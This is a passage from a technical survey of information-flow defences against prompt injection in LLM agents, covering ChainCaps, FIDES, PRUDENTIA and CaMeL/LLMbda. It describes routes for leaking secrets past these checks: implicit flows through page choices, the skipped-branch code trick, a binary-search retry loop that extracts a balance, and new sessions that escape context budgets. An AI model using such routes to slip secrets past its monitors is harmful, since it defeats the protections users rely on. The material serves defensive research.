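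Jiang and colleagues say that they modelled one idea from each system for those two rows, so the rows don't measure FIDES or PFI themselves. They used a single secrecy level on every value for FIDES and isolation between functions for PFI. But systems like FIDES can label data with its permitted readers, as FLOWSH does, and those labels capture much of what a sink budget does.

The replay leaves out even more of PFI's design. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system in which one agent handles trusted data and another, with fewer privileges, handles the rest. The trusted agent receives an ID in place of the untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in the text never reaches it. An agent built like this would have behaved differently from the start, and replaying an ordinary agent's recorded behavior can't show that difference.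 In the paper's own evaluation, PFI reduced successful attacks to zero on two benchmarks. The replay is some evidence that sink budgets can express policies that a two-level label can't, but it doesn't show how the three systems rank.

ChainCaps' replay figures look surprisingly low for a system that stopped nearly every live attack. They are close to the share of attacks that succeeded with no defence. Many recorded runs probably had no attack step to block because the model had refused, although Jiang and colleagues describe the replay as covering traces that attempt the attack.

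### Manifest quality

The largest differences in the evaluation came from who wrote the manifests. Expert manifests blocked 100 percent of attacks and manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9 percent, with no loss of ordinary work in either case. Naive manifests blocked 27.3 percent and let only half the ordinary tasks finish, so their authors had made mistakes in both directions. (All three blocking rates are multiples of one eleventh, so the number of attacks behind them may be small.)

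Karunanithi argues that even a high blocking rate can be misleading. An agent with many tools has many confidential sources, and one wrong budget is enough to open a way out. If each of S sources has a wrong budget with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one opening = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>S</sup>

With p = 0.08, ChainCaps blocks 92 percent of attacks whether the agent has few tools or many. But the chance of at least one opening rises with the number of confidential sources, from 22 percent with three to over 99 percent with 60. Karunanithi confirmed this by running thousands of synthetic tool collections through the ChainCaps software. The intersection rule didn't repair any of the wrong budgets, as expected, because the transforms in the test passed everything on.

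Real mistakes cluster rather than occurring independently, because some authors are more careless than others. This clustering lowers the chance that a given collection has an opening. Karunanithi gave 15 language models the company's policy, asked them to write manifests for 19 confidential sources, and used the results to estimate how strongly errors cluster. With that much clustering, the chance of an opening among 60 sources falls from over 99 percent to about 35 percent, while the share of attacks blocked stays at about 92 percent.

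He then had the same models write manifests for 114 real tools from four public MCP servers, including GitHub's. Of these tools, 93 return data that should not go to arbitrary web addresses. With only the tools' descriptions to work from, the models wrote manifests that blocked 89 percent of attacks on average, and 9 of the 15 sets of manifests let at least one attack through. With a written policy to follow, 6 of the 15 sets did. Under the policy, the three strongest models made only one mistake that let an attack through in 279 decisions, so one of their three sets blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

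To exploit a wrong budget, a real attacker would have to find the affected source and get the agent to use it, whereas Karunanithi tested every confidential source in turn. But prompt injection lets an attacker try many times, and the theorem gives no protection once the budget is wrong. The software also can't easily detect the mistake, because a budget that allows everything is correct for a public source.

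### Implicit flows that the context budget stops

Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to explicit flows and exclude covert channels and implicit flows through the model's hidden state. However, ChainCaps' rules appear to stop some implicit flows as well.

ChainCaps blocks the leak through the choice between pages A and B, provided the manifest treats opening a web page as a sink that needs `send_http`. Once the agent has read the payroll file, the context budget no longer includes that privilege, so the proxy refuses to open either page, even though both addresses are constants. An injected instruction to repeat the test with new thresholds also fails, because the proxy refuses even the first request.

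For forbidden sinks, ChainCaps therefore enforces something close to the strict rule from the discussion of noninterference, that an agent takes no publicly visible action after reading a secret. This is stronger than the theorem, which covers only data that contributes to the arguments. The stronger protection holds as long as the sink is in the manifest, the call passes through the proxy, and the secret was read earlier in the same session.

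### Implicit flows that get through

The context budget has no effect on sinks that the policy permits. The policy allows payroll data in temporary files, so the agent can create a file named `a` if the salary is above $50,000 and one named `b` if it isn't. Any other program that can list the directory can learn which is true, and no budget limits what that program does next. This doesn't violate the policy, which would also have let the agent write the salary itself to a file. A manifest author who permits a sink should assume that anyone who can observe it, even someone who can see only that a file has appeared, could learn everything the agent has read.

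Reads that outsiders can see are a worse problem, because a manifest author can easily declare a tool that fetches web pages as only a source. The proxy then has no sink to check, and the leak through pages A and B is possible again. An agent could even leak the salary explicitly by putting it in the address. Kim and colleagues avoid this in FLOWSH by treating every web request as a possible disclosure, including GET requests that only ask for a page. They cite a case in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki and exchanged messages with other agents. Karunanithi says his figures for real tools are a lower bound because they don't include mistakes about whether a tool is a source or a sink.

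A block can also leak information. Suppose an agent publishes a digest of public news every morning, and one day its user has it check the payroll file first. The proxy then blocks the digest. Readers who notice the missing digest can guess that the agent has read something restricted, and if the user asks for payroll checks only during salary reviews, they can guess that a review is under way. They still learn nothing about the salaries, because the proxy blocks the digest regardless of what the file contains.

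That changes if the budget depends on what the agent finds. For example, a mailbox tool might mark confidential messages as restricted but leave an empty search result unrestricted. If the agent searches for messages about a merger and then tries to publish a digest, the digest appears only if the search found nothing, so its readers can learn whether such messages exist. The manifests in Karunanithi's study prevent this by setting one budget for each source tool, so that an empty result is as restricted as a full one. A system that labels individual items has to be more careful. FLOWSH, for instance, labels the names in a directory as well as the contents of the files. It also records an attempt to create or delete a file as a read of the name, because success or failure can reveal whether the file already existed.

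An agent can also get around the context budget by starting a new session, if the new session starts with an unlimited budget. The salary is no longer in the model's context, but the changes the agent made by creating or deleting files remain. If a tool in the new session reports on those files without a restriction, the agent can act on the salary in public. It doesn't have to copy any of the salary's digits, because the presence of file `a` is enough. FLOWSH stores labels with the files so that the labels survive into later sessions. Kravchenko and colleagues apply the same reasoning to side conversations in APPA, which start with the label of the main conversation. If side conversations started without restrictions, an agent could remove the restrictions on confidential data by opening one.

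Labels on files don't prevent leaks through timing. An agent might summarize payroll records in one session and publish the news digest in the next. Even if the second session inherits nothing from the first, the digest comes out later on days when the payroll job takes longer, so a regular reader can estimate how many payroll records there were to summarize. The budgets determine which calls the agent can make, and they allow it to publish the digest, whose contents are public, at any hour. Kravchenko and colleagues likewise place timing channels outside APPA's guarantees.

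## FIDES: a guarantee stated as explicit secrecy

ChainCaps protects a payroll file by refusing most actions once the agent has read it. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides the file from the model for as long as the task allows, so it can refuse fewer actions. Its designers also name the formal property behind their guarantee, explicit secrecy, so readers can work out which leaks the guarantee doesn't cover.

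### The planning loop and two policies

Costa and colleagues divide the agent into two pieces of ordinary code, a planner and a planning loop. The planner takes the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer. The planning loop carries out the action and attaches labels. Each label has an integrity part (trusted or untrusted) and a set of permitted readers.

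The model's reply gets the context label. If the reply requests a tool call, one label describes the decision to make the call, and each argument has its own label. The tool's result gets the combined label of the call, the arguments and all the stored data the tool may read. Any stored data the tool may change gets this combined label too.

Before a tool runs, the loop checks the request against a policy. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the policy looks at the label of the call, ℓ<sub>f</sub>, and the labels of its n arguments:

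ℓ<sub>f</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub> must be trusted

The confidentiality policy applies to tools that send data out. If S is the set of people who may read an argument, and R is the set of people who can read the channel it goes to, then

R ⊆ S

The confidentiality policy alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage. An injected instruction can still make the agent send a document, though only to people already allowed to read it.

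A tool can require both policies or just one of the two. The looser setting lets confidential data go to anyone, provided nothing untrusted influenced the call. Costa and colleagues call this robust declassification and assume that a release in a trusted context is intentional. The looser setting permits the email to the mortgage lender without any special arrangement, but it also permits an email that the model addresses to the wrong person, as long as everything the model had read was trusted.

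### Hiding results in variables

With these rules alone, one email from a stranger would make the rest of the session untrusted. FIDES avoids this with variables. When a tool returns data whose label is stricter than the context label, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can use the name as an argument in a tool call, and the planner swaps in the content just before the call runs. The content keeps its own label, and the context label doesn't change.

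For example, a user might ask the agent to send the top three emails in her mailbox to a colleague on Slack. The model that chooses the actions can request the calls to read and send the emails without seeing their text, so an instruction inside an email never reaches it.

If the user wants a summary, the planner sends the variable to a quarantined model, a second language model with no tools, and stores the answer in another variable. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it can't make the quarantined model call a tool. The basic idea comes from Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023.

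When the next step depends on what the data says, the planner can inspect a variable, which reveals the content and raises the context label. To reveal less, it can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list. This restriction is enforced by constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing text outside a given format. For example, a planner handling meeting requests would check only whether an email contains one. If it does, the planner would have the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then pass that variable to the calendar tool.

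Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one response solve it whatever the data are, and data-dependent otherwise. This distinction closely matches the one between tasks that require implicit flows and tasks that don't. An agent that solves a data-dependent task must behave differently for at least two versions of the data, and anyone who can see the difference learns something about the data.

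### The definition of explicit secrecy

Schoepe and colleagues introduced explicit secrecy in 2016 to describe what taint trackers achieve. Their definition divides a running program into control, which determines what happens next, and state, which holds the data. In FIDES, control is the planner's memory σ and the latest message m, and state is the datastore d, which contains the files, mailboxes and other records that tools read and change.

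Each run also has an effect function g. It takes any datastore and returns what that datastore would look like after the same tool calls with the same arguments. Two datastores are low-equivalent, written d<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> d<sub>2</sub>, if all their public entries match. In the version that Costa and colleagues use, an agent in the situation (σ, m) satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d<sub>1</sub> and every partial run from it with effect g,

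d<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> d<sub>2</sub> implies g(d<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> g(d<sub>2</sub>), for every d<sub>2</sub>

An agent runs on some data, and we record its tool calls. If we then replay exactly those calls on a datastore with the same public entries but different secrets, the public entries must come out the same. The replay does not test what the agent would have done if it had started with the other secrets.

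Schoepe and colleagues put the requirement in terms of what an observer knows. Before the run, the observer considers a certain set of secrets possible. Seeing the public effects of g must not rule out any of them, so for every starting datastore d<sub>0</sub>, the set

{ d : d =<sub>L</sub> d<sub>0</sub> and g(d) =<sub>L</sub> g(d<sub>0</sub>) }

has to contain every d that is low-equivalent to d<sub>0</sub>.

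The salary agent shows what this guarantee leaves out. Suppose the two datastores differ only in one salary, and the public entries are the visit counts of pages A and B, both starting at zero. The agent reads the payroll file, then opens A if the salary is above $50,000 and B otherwise.

| | Salary $48,000 | Salary $92,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits after the agent's own run | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
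| Visits after replaying the first agent's calls | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| Visits after replaying the second agent's calls | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 0 |

The agent satisfies explicit secrecy because the two columns match within each replay. It violates noninterference because the columns differ in the top row, which the operator of the pages sees.

Now suppose a tool makes the comparison. The model calls `open_tax_page()`, and the tool looks up the salary and opens A or B. FIDES' definition treats a tool call as a single step, so the replay includes whatever the tool does inside that step. Replaying the call on the other datastore opens the other page, so the agent violates explicit secrecy. When the model makes the choice, the operator learns the same bit, but the agent satisfies the definition.

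A program can satisfy noninterference and still violate explicit secrecy, so explicit secrecy isn't simply a weaker noninterference. Schoepe and colleagues give the example `if h = 0 then out h else out 0`, which always outputs 0 and so leaks nothing. It violates explicit secrecy because replaying `out h` with another secret would print that secret.

### When the model retypes a secret

Taken literally, the definition permits far more than page choices. Suppose the model reads the payroll file and types "$48,000" into an email to an outsider. If the salary in the other datastore is $92,000, the argument in the replay is still "$48,000", because it belongs to a message and messages count as control. The public outcome is identical, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy even though it emailed the salary to an outsider.

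FIDES itself would catch this, because the argument carries the payroll file's label and the confidentiality policy blocks it from being sent. The labels therefore protect more than the formula requires, and the formula describes the system poorly. Schoepe and colleagues suggest counting every part of a program that directly contains secrets as state, which would include the agent's conversation once it has read the payroll file. A better definition for agents might treat the arguments in a model's message as data and the tool's name as control, which is roughly how FIDES assigns its labels.

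The same problem affects the usual justification for ignoring control flow. Schoepe and colleagues prove that if a program satisfies explicit secrecy, an observer learns nothing beyond what its branch conditions reveal. Those conditions may be a few yes-or-no tests in an ordinary program, but a language model's reply is a choice among all the texts it could have written, so a single "branch" could reveal everything in the conversation.

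### Labels on the call and labels on the arguments

Kolluri and colleagues write a policy as a limit on the call's label and another on each argument's label. This notation shows that the two FIDES policies check different labels.

| Policy | Label of the call | Labels of the arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequential action, as defined | must be trusted | must be trusted |
| Consequential action, as tested | must be trusted | unchecked |
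| Confidentiality | unchecked | recipients must be permitted readers |

FIDES covers implicit flows for integrity. If a stranger's review leads the model to place an order, the call is untrusted and the policy blocks it. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues dropped the integrity check on arguments, so the policy covered only the decision to act. An untrusted bank account number in a variable could then go into a payment the user had requested.

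For confidentiality, nothing limits who may learn that a call took place. This is often harmless because an argument the model writes itself, such as the address of page A, carries the context label.

The gap appears when the argument comes from a variable. Suppose the agent fetches two public news articles, which FIDES stores in variables because they are untrusted. The agent then inspects the salary and posts the first article to a public channel if the salary is above $50,000 and the second if it isn't. Anyone may read either article, so the confidentiality policy allows both posts. The call itself has the salary's label, but the policy doesn't check that label. A tool without arguments, such as one that sets off a public alarm, has the same problem.

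### Is noninterference too strict for agents?

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference because it would bar almost every public action after a secret read.

That description fits a simple agent that shows the model every result, but it fits FIDES less well. When the planner stores the payroll file in a variable, the model learns nothing about the salary, so its later choices can't depend on the salary. A check on the readers that the call's label permits would therefore restrict public actions only after the planner had inspected a secret. An agent could still forward the payroll file to an accountant without reading it, and then post the lunch menu.

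For this to work, the system must hide the number of items as well as their contents. In one trace that Costa and colleagues published, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The model never sees the messages, but it sees one set of placeholders for each message and picks the channel whose list is empty. Its context still counts as trusted, although anyone who could post in these channels could have changed the outcome. A list of confidential records would reveal its length in the same way unless the label covered the whole list.

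The stricter check would mainly hurt tasks in which a visible action has to depend on a secret. Such an action does reveal something, so refusing it isn't exactly a false alarm, but the user may well want it anyway. The system therefore needs a way to make exceptions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points to two established options between ignoring implicit flows and banning them: measuring how much a program reveals, and declaring the permitted releases explicitly.

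Results from FLOWSH, which shares several designers with FIDES, suggest that a stricter rule is tolerable. A web request, whatever it contains, can go ahead only if the context is trusted, the destination is a permitted reader or a person approves. Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox, with both systems requesting approval for every action they couldn't guarantee to be safe. On office tasks, FLOWSH made 5.8 times fewer approval requests per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. Because it makes an exception for trusted contexts, FLOWSH doesn't enforce noninterference either.

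Noninterference is restrictive, which is a good reason not to demand it everywhere but a weaker reason not to check who can read a call. A limit on the call's label fits the notation that Kolluri and colleagues already use, and variables make that limit less restrictive.

### Output types as a bit budget

The yes-or-no answers from the quarantined model offer a way to measure a release. FIDES can add a type to each label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

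bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A boolean carries at most one bit. A choice from k options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> k bits, or about 1.6 for three options, and a string has no fixed limit. A policy might therefore allow a boolean derived from a secret to affect a public action but refuse a string from the same source. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses a similar restriction to protect integrity. Its quarantined agent can send the privileged agent only certain data types, which exclude free text.

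The limit applies to each answer separately. If the planner asks n yes-or-no questions, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible sets of answers, so together the answers can carry up to n bits. Seventeen answers are therefore enough to identify the salary.

FIDES' labels can't keep track of this total. The join of two types is the smallest type that covers both, so

bool ⊔ bool = bool

After 17 answers the combined label is still "bool", so a policy that allows one boolean answer allows all 17. A lattice records the most sensitive thing that went into a result, but combining a label with itself changes nothing. The label therefore doesn't record how many answers were combined, and enforcing a budget requires a separate counter.

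*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for agents that extend and improve themselves, includes such a counter. It keeps a ledger for each kind of information, such as payroll data, and charges every outgoing message M an upper bound on what it could reveal:

I(secret; M) ≤ H(M) ≤ length of M once encoded

Here I is the information that M gives about the secret, and H is the entropy of M, the average information in the whole message. The number of bits counted depends on the encoding. A 30-character web address, at eight bits per character, counts as 240 bits if the ledger counts the text. If the recipient already has a fixed menu of two pages and the agent sends only a position in the menu, the same choice counts as one bit. Under either encoding, the bits add up over repeated questions.

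A small number of bits is less reassuring for integrity. In another published FIDES trace, a user asks for a hotel reservation in Paris if the hotel's rating is above 4. The quarantined model answers `true`, the planner inspects the answer, and the agent books the room. A hotel owner who plants an instruction in a review needs only that one bit to get the booking. Costa and colleagues argue that a boolean is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection, which is reasonable if an injection means new instructions to the planner, but the boolean can still decide between two actions that the user has already authorised.

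### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They paired each task with every attack in its setting. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions in the data.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, though AgentDojo's scoring counted three against FIDES that Costa and colleagues inspected and judged not to be real successes. The policies therefore provide the guarantee, and the variables reduce how much usefulness the agent loses when the policies are enforced.

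The zero result depends on favourable labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real deployment wouldn't have a list of the places where attackers will write. The test also provides little evidence about confidentiality, because FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted and didn't take secrecy into account. The test didn't use constrained decoding, so it provides no evidence about the bit budget.

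Enforcing the guarantee considerably reduces the number of tasks completed. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks using OpenAI's o1, the stronger of the two models in the study. The last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
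| Basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

FIDES recovers about 16 of the 40 points that a basic agent loses when policy checks are on. With GPT-4o it recovers only about eight, partly because that model often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues describe the overall loss as modest, and one of their headline figures is a 6.3-point gap between FIDES and the basic agent. That gap was measured without policy checks, and so without the guarantee.

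Better models should reduce the errors with variables, but they can't remove all the loss. About 43 percent of the Slack tasks and 44 percent of the banking tasks are data-dependent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy is meant to prevent.

Some of the successes were lucky. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were in variables that the agent didn't inspect. It saw a large amount, decided the transaction was suspicious and changed the password, which happened to be the correct action.

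### PRUDENTIA and the number of approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to systems like FIDES because many real agents already ask a person before any consequential action. An unprotected agent that completes 84 percent of its tasks in a benchmark might need approval for most of them, whereas FIDES needs it only when a policy check fails. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals and the total number of approvals across completed tasks.

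The PRUDENTIA agent uses FIDES' enforcement but tells the model about the policies and labels. Before revealing a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the content and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the content as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the shares of tasks completed without any approval were as follows:

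| Agent | Completed without approval |
| --- | --- |
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals in total, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2 percent compared with 75.7). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals. The user tasks in WASP were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to read untrusted text.

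These figures are for a person who always decides correctly. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Endorsement reduces the number of prompts but makes each decision matter more. A user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction makes that instruction trusted for the rest of the session.

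PRUDENTIA doesn't close the gap in the confidentiality policy. It uses the same policies as FIDES, and its variables hide only untrusted data. If designers added a check on who can see a call, PRUDENTIA's planning method might help, because a model that knew the rule could finish its public actions before reading a secret.

### FIDES in Microsoft's products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so makes its context private. The tool for posting comments accepts only a public context, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the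 user.

This check is stricter than the confidentiality policy in the original work. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework blocks calls to a tool with a confidentiality cap whenever the context exceeds the cap, regardless of the arguments. The agent therefore couldn't reveal the salary by choosing between two public articles. The protection applies only to tools whose developers have set a cap.

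It also depends on labels that developers can forget. The announcement says the framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, while the documentation says untrusted and public. Either way, an unlabelled payroll tool leaves the context public, so a later comment containing a salary passes the check.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes further prototypes. GitHub's MCP server can now label its results, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental setting that enforces policies for some of the server's tools. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels and policies to servers without them. Its example policy for Teams, Microsoft's chat program, allows a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel may read the message's content, and otherwise asks the user. The policy checks who may read the content, not who may read the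 call, so it would allow a leak through the choice between two public articles.

For servers without detailed policies, the same post suggests a simpler rule based on the description supplied with each tool. A read-only tool that accesses the open web may run only if all its arguments are public. Under this rule, an agent that had seen the salary could not open page A or page B, because it would have to write the address itself.

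## CaMeL and the LLMbda calculus: tracking the agent's branches

When FIDES posts one of two public articles depending on a salary, a language model makes the choice internally, so a monitor has no `if` statement to read. CaMeL, a defence by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, moves many such choices into ordinary code. A model writes a program for the whole task, and an interpreter runs it and can track each branch taken. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that secrets can still leak from CaMeL through its branches. They propose a small programming language, LLMbda, whose rules track branches more strictly, and they prove what those rules guarantee.

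### How CaMeL works

Like FIDES, CaMeL processes untrusted data with a quarantined model that has no tools. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program that calls the tools, but it never reads untrusted data directly. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a policy before a sensitive tool runs.

Unlike a simple taint tracker, CaMeL handles some implicit flows. Suppose an agent manages a bank account and its program contains this line:

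`if account.balance > threshold: send_email(attacker, "rich!")`

The message is a constant, so a tracker that follows only explicit flows would let it through. CaMeL blocks it because the condition reads the balance, which makes the interpreter treat everything inside the branch as secret, including the decision to send an email.

### The branch that the program skips

A program can get around this by changing a variable inside the branch and sending the email later. The trick goes back to a 1974 paper by Fenton. In outline, the program is:

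```
tmp = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

CaMeL labels a variable secret when the program changes it inside a secret branch. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its old label. The two runs below use a threshold of $500,000.

| Step | Balance $300,000 | Balance $800,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
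| Start | `tmp` and `rich` are True and public | `tmp` and `rich` are True and public |
| Compare the balance | skipped, so `tmp` stays True and public | `tmp` becomes False and secret |
| `if tmp` | `rich` becomes False and stays public | skipped, so `rich` stays True and public |
| `if rich` | no email | CaMeL allows the email |

At the end of both runs, `rich` is public and equals the answer to the question about the balance. In the second run, the interpreter has marked `tmp` as secret, but it executes no assignment to `rich` where it could pass that label on.

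*Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) traces a nearly identical program and calls a variable like `tmp` partially leaked, because it depends on the secret but is labelled secret in only one of the two runs. A partial leak is enough for an attacker who can notice a missing email. If the program tested `tmp` directly, it would send the email when the balance was low and nothing when it was high. The second variable makes the leak full by giving the program a public copy of the answer, which it can put into any message.

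One remedy is Austin and Flanagan's no-sensitive-upgrade check, the strict monitor from the discussion of hidden implicit flows. It would stop the program at `tmp = False` if the balance were $800,000 and let it run to the end if the balance were $300,000. Neither run would send an email, but someone who could see whether the program had finished would still learn one bit about the balance.

Austin and Flanagan propose a more permissive rule that lets some harmless programs finish, such as one that overwrites `tmp` with a constant before using it. The rule gives `tmp` a third label, "partially leaked", and stops the program only if it uses `tmp` in a sensitive way, such as testing it in a condition. They prove that the rule never stops a program that the stricter check would let finish.

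A compiler could instead examine both branches before the program starts, as Denning and Denning proposed. Two recent agent systems described by Garby and colleagues do something similar with the type checkers of Haskell and Scala. But Garby and colleagues enforce their own rules at run time because they want to cover agents that write new code during a run.

### The retry loop

CaMeL's second leak comes from outside the interpreter. If a program fails, an ordinary Python loop calls the privileged model again for another attempt. The interpreter tracks labels within each attempt, but the loop doesn't, so each new attempt starts without restrictions even though it depends on what went wrong in the last one.

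CaMeL's policy correctly stops the one-line program if the balance is above the threshold, and otherwise the program finishes. No email leaves in either case, but the outcome is visible to whatever controls the loop, which can then rerun the program with a new threshold.

Suppose the balance is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,048,575, which gives 2<sup>20</sup> possibilities. Each attempt can halve that number, so it takes log₂ 2<sup>20</sup> = 20 attempts to find the exact balance. If the balance is $612,345, the first four attempts give the following results.

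| Test | Result | Remaining range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $524,288? | blocked | $524,288 to $1,048,575 |
| At least $786,432? | finishes | $524,288 to $786,431 |
| At least $655,360? | finishes | $524,288 to $655,359 |
| At least $589,824? | blocked | $589,824 to $655,359 |

Sixteen more attempts reduce the remaining 65,536 values to one. The privileged model can then write the balance into the next program as an ordinary number. The interpreter doesn't restrict numbers that the privileged model wrote itself, so the program can email the balance to anyone.

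This works only if something steers the loop. An honest privileged model wouldn't normally write these programs, and CaMeL keeps injected instructions away from it. Such instructions might still get through in error messages, which Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL censors to limit the damage, though without a formal guarantee. Censoring an error's text doesn't hide that the attempt failed. Limiting retries helps more, because with five attempts an attacker could only narrow the balance to a range of 32,768 values.

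The same weakness affected older tools for information-flow control. In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld studied programs that an attacker can run repeatedly with new inputs. Let h be a secret and l a number the attacker chooses. A program that loops forever when h = l lets the attacker test one guess per run. A program that loops forever when h and l have a 1 in the same binary position lets the attacker read h one bit at a time. Jif, a version of Java with information-flow checks, accepts programs of this kind. In a quick test with one of them, Birgisson and Sabelfeld extracted about a bit per second, fast enough to recover a credit card number within a minute.

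A program that loops forever whenever h isn't zero reveals the same fact about h however often the attacker runs it, so repetition alone doesn't leak more. Birgisson and Sabelfeld therefore forbid secret data and attacker-controlled data from jointly affecting whether a program finishes. In an agent, this rule would stop a web page from supplying the thresholds, but not a compromised privileged model, because CaMeL treats that model's output as trusted.

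### A label on the current branch

LLMbda is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is built from functions. Every value has a label. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current branch, written pc for "program counter", which combines the labels of all the data that led the program there. Garby and colleagues prove that any value V a program computes has a label at least as strict as that of its branch:

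pc ⊑ label(V)

A conditional in LLMbda always returns a value, whichever branch it takes, and that value carries the label of the condition. The leaking program therefore becomes:

```
let tmp = if balance > threshold then false else true in
let rich = if tmp then false else true in ...
```

Both variables are secret in both runs. The program can't leave `tmp` unchanged by skipping an assignment, because it has no assignments to skip.

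The same rule covers the gap in FIDES' confidentiality policy. If a program picks one of two public articles based on a salary, the chosen article gets the salary's label and can't be passed to a tool that accepts only public input. Garby and colleagues note that changing one label in the rule for calling functions would make LLMbda ignore control flow, as FIDES' confidentiality policy does.

Some choices still happen inside the model, where nobody can see the comparison being made. To account for them, LLMbda gives each conversation a context label. The interpreter runs the model's reply as code, with that label as the branch label. Once the salary is in the conversation, everything the model then writes counts as part of a branch on the salary.

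### Conversations that a program can copy and clear

The conversation is the one thing an LLMbda program changes in place, so a skipped branch could still leak a secret through it. Garby and colleagues show this with a program that first tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Either way, it ends by asking the model for x. When the secret is false, the program skips the second message, so the conversation would keep its public label and the model's answer would reveal the secret. LLMbda prevents this by stopping the program when it tries to send a message to a public conversation from a branch that depends on a secret.

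Two commands limit label creep. `fork` runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original. `clear` empties the conversation and resets its label to that of the current branch. Together they can implement a quarantined model in a few lines of code. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, asks the model about the untrusted text and returns the answer. The answer keeps its untrusted label, while the main conversation stays trusted. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas a programmer using LLMbda can choose where to apply it.

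Garby and colleagues show the difference with an agent that has to send a meeting reminder. The last email in the mailbox, apparently from Bob, includes a postscript asking for a cancellation instead. An agent that reads the email in its main conversation obeys the postscript. A second agent writes its program before it sees the email, and uses a quarantined model only to extract the sender's address. The email tool requires a trusted subject and text. Both are constants in the program, so the reminder goes out correctly.

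The address has to come from the email, so the policy doesn't require a trusted recipient. Whoever wrote the email can still influence who receives the reminder.

### Termination-insensitive noninterference, with probabilities

LLMbda can't satisfy ordinary noninterference, because its checks may stop a program in one run and not in another. Termination-insensitive noninterference allows for this by comparing only runs that finish. If two runs have the same public inputs but different secrets, and both finish, their public results must match. The condition doesn't apply if either run loops forever or is stopped by a check.

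Because language models choose words partly at random, Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of the possible results. Suppose an agent writes a greeting, and its behaviour depends on a secret in this way:

| Result | Probability if the secret is 0 | Probability if the secret is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hello" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Hi" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doesn't finish | 0 | 0.5 |

The two columns would be the same if the unfinished runs in the second had finished with "Hi". Garby and colleagues call such distributions compatible. Let μ<sub>0</sub>(q) and μ<sub>1</sub>(q) be the probabilities that a run finishes and the observer sees result q. The distributions are compatible, written μ<sub>0</sub> ⌣ μ<sub>1</sub>, if there is some ω such that

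μ<sub>0</sub>(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ<sub>1</sub>(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ<sub>q</sub> ω(q) ≤ 1

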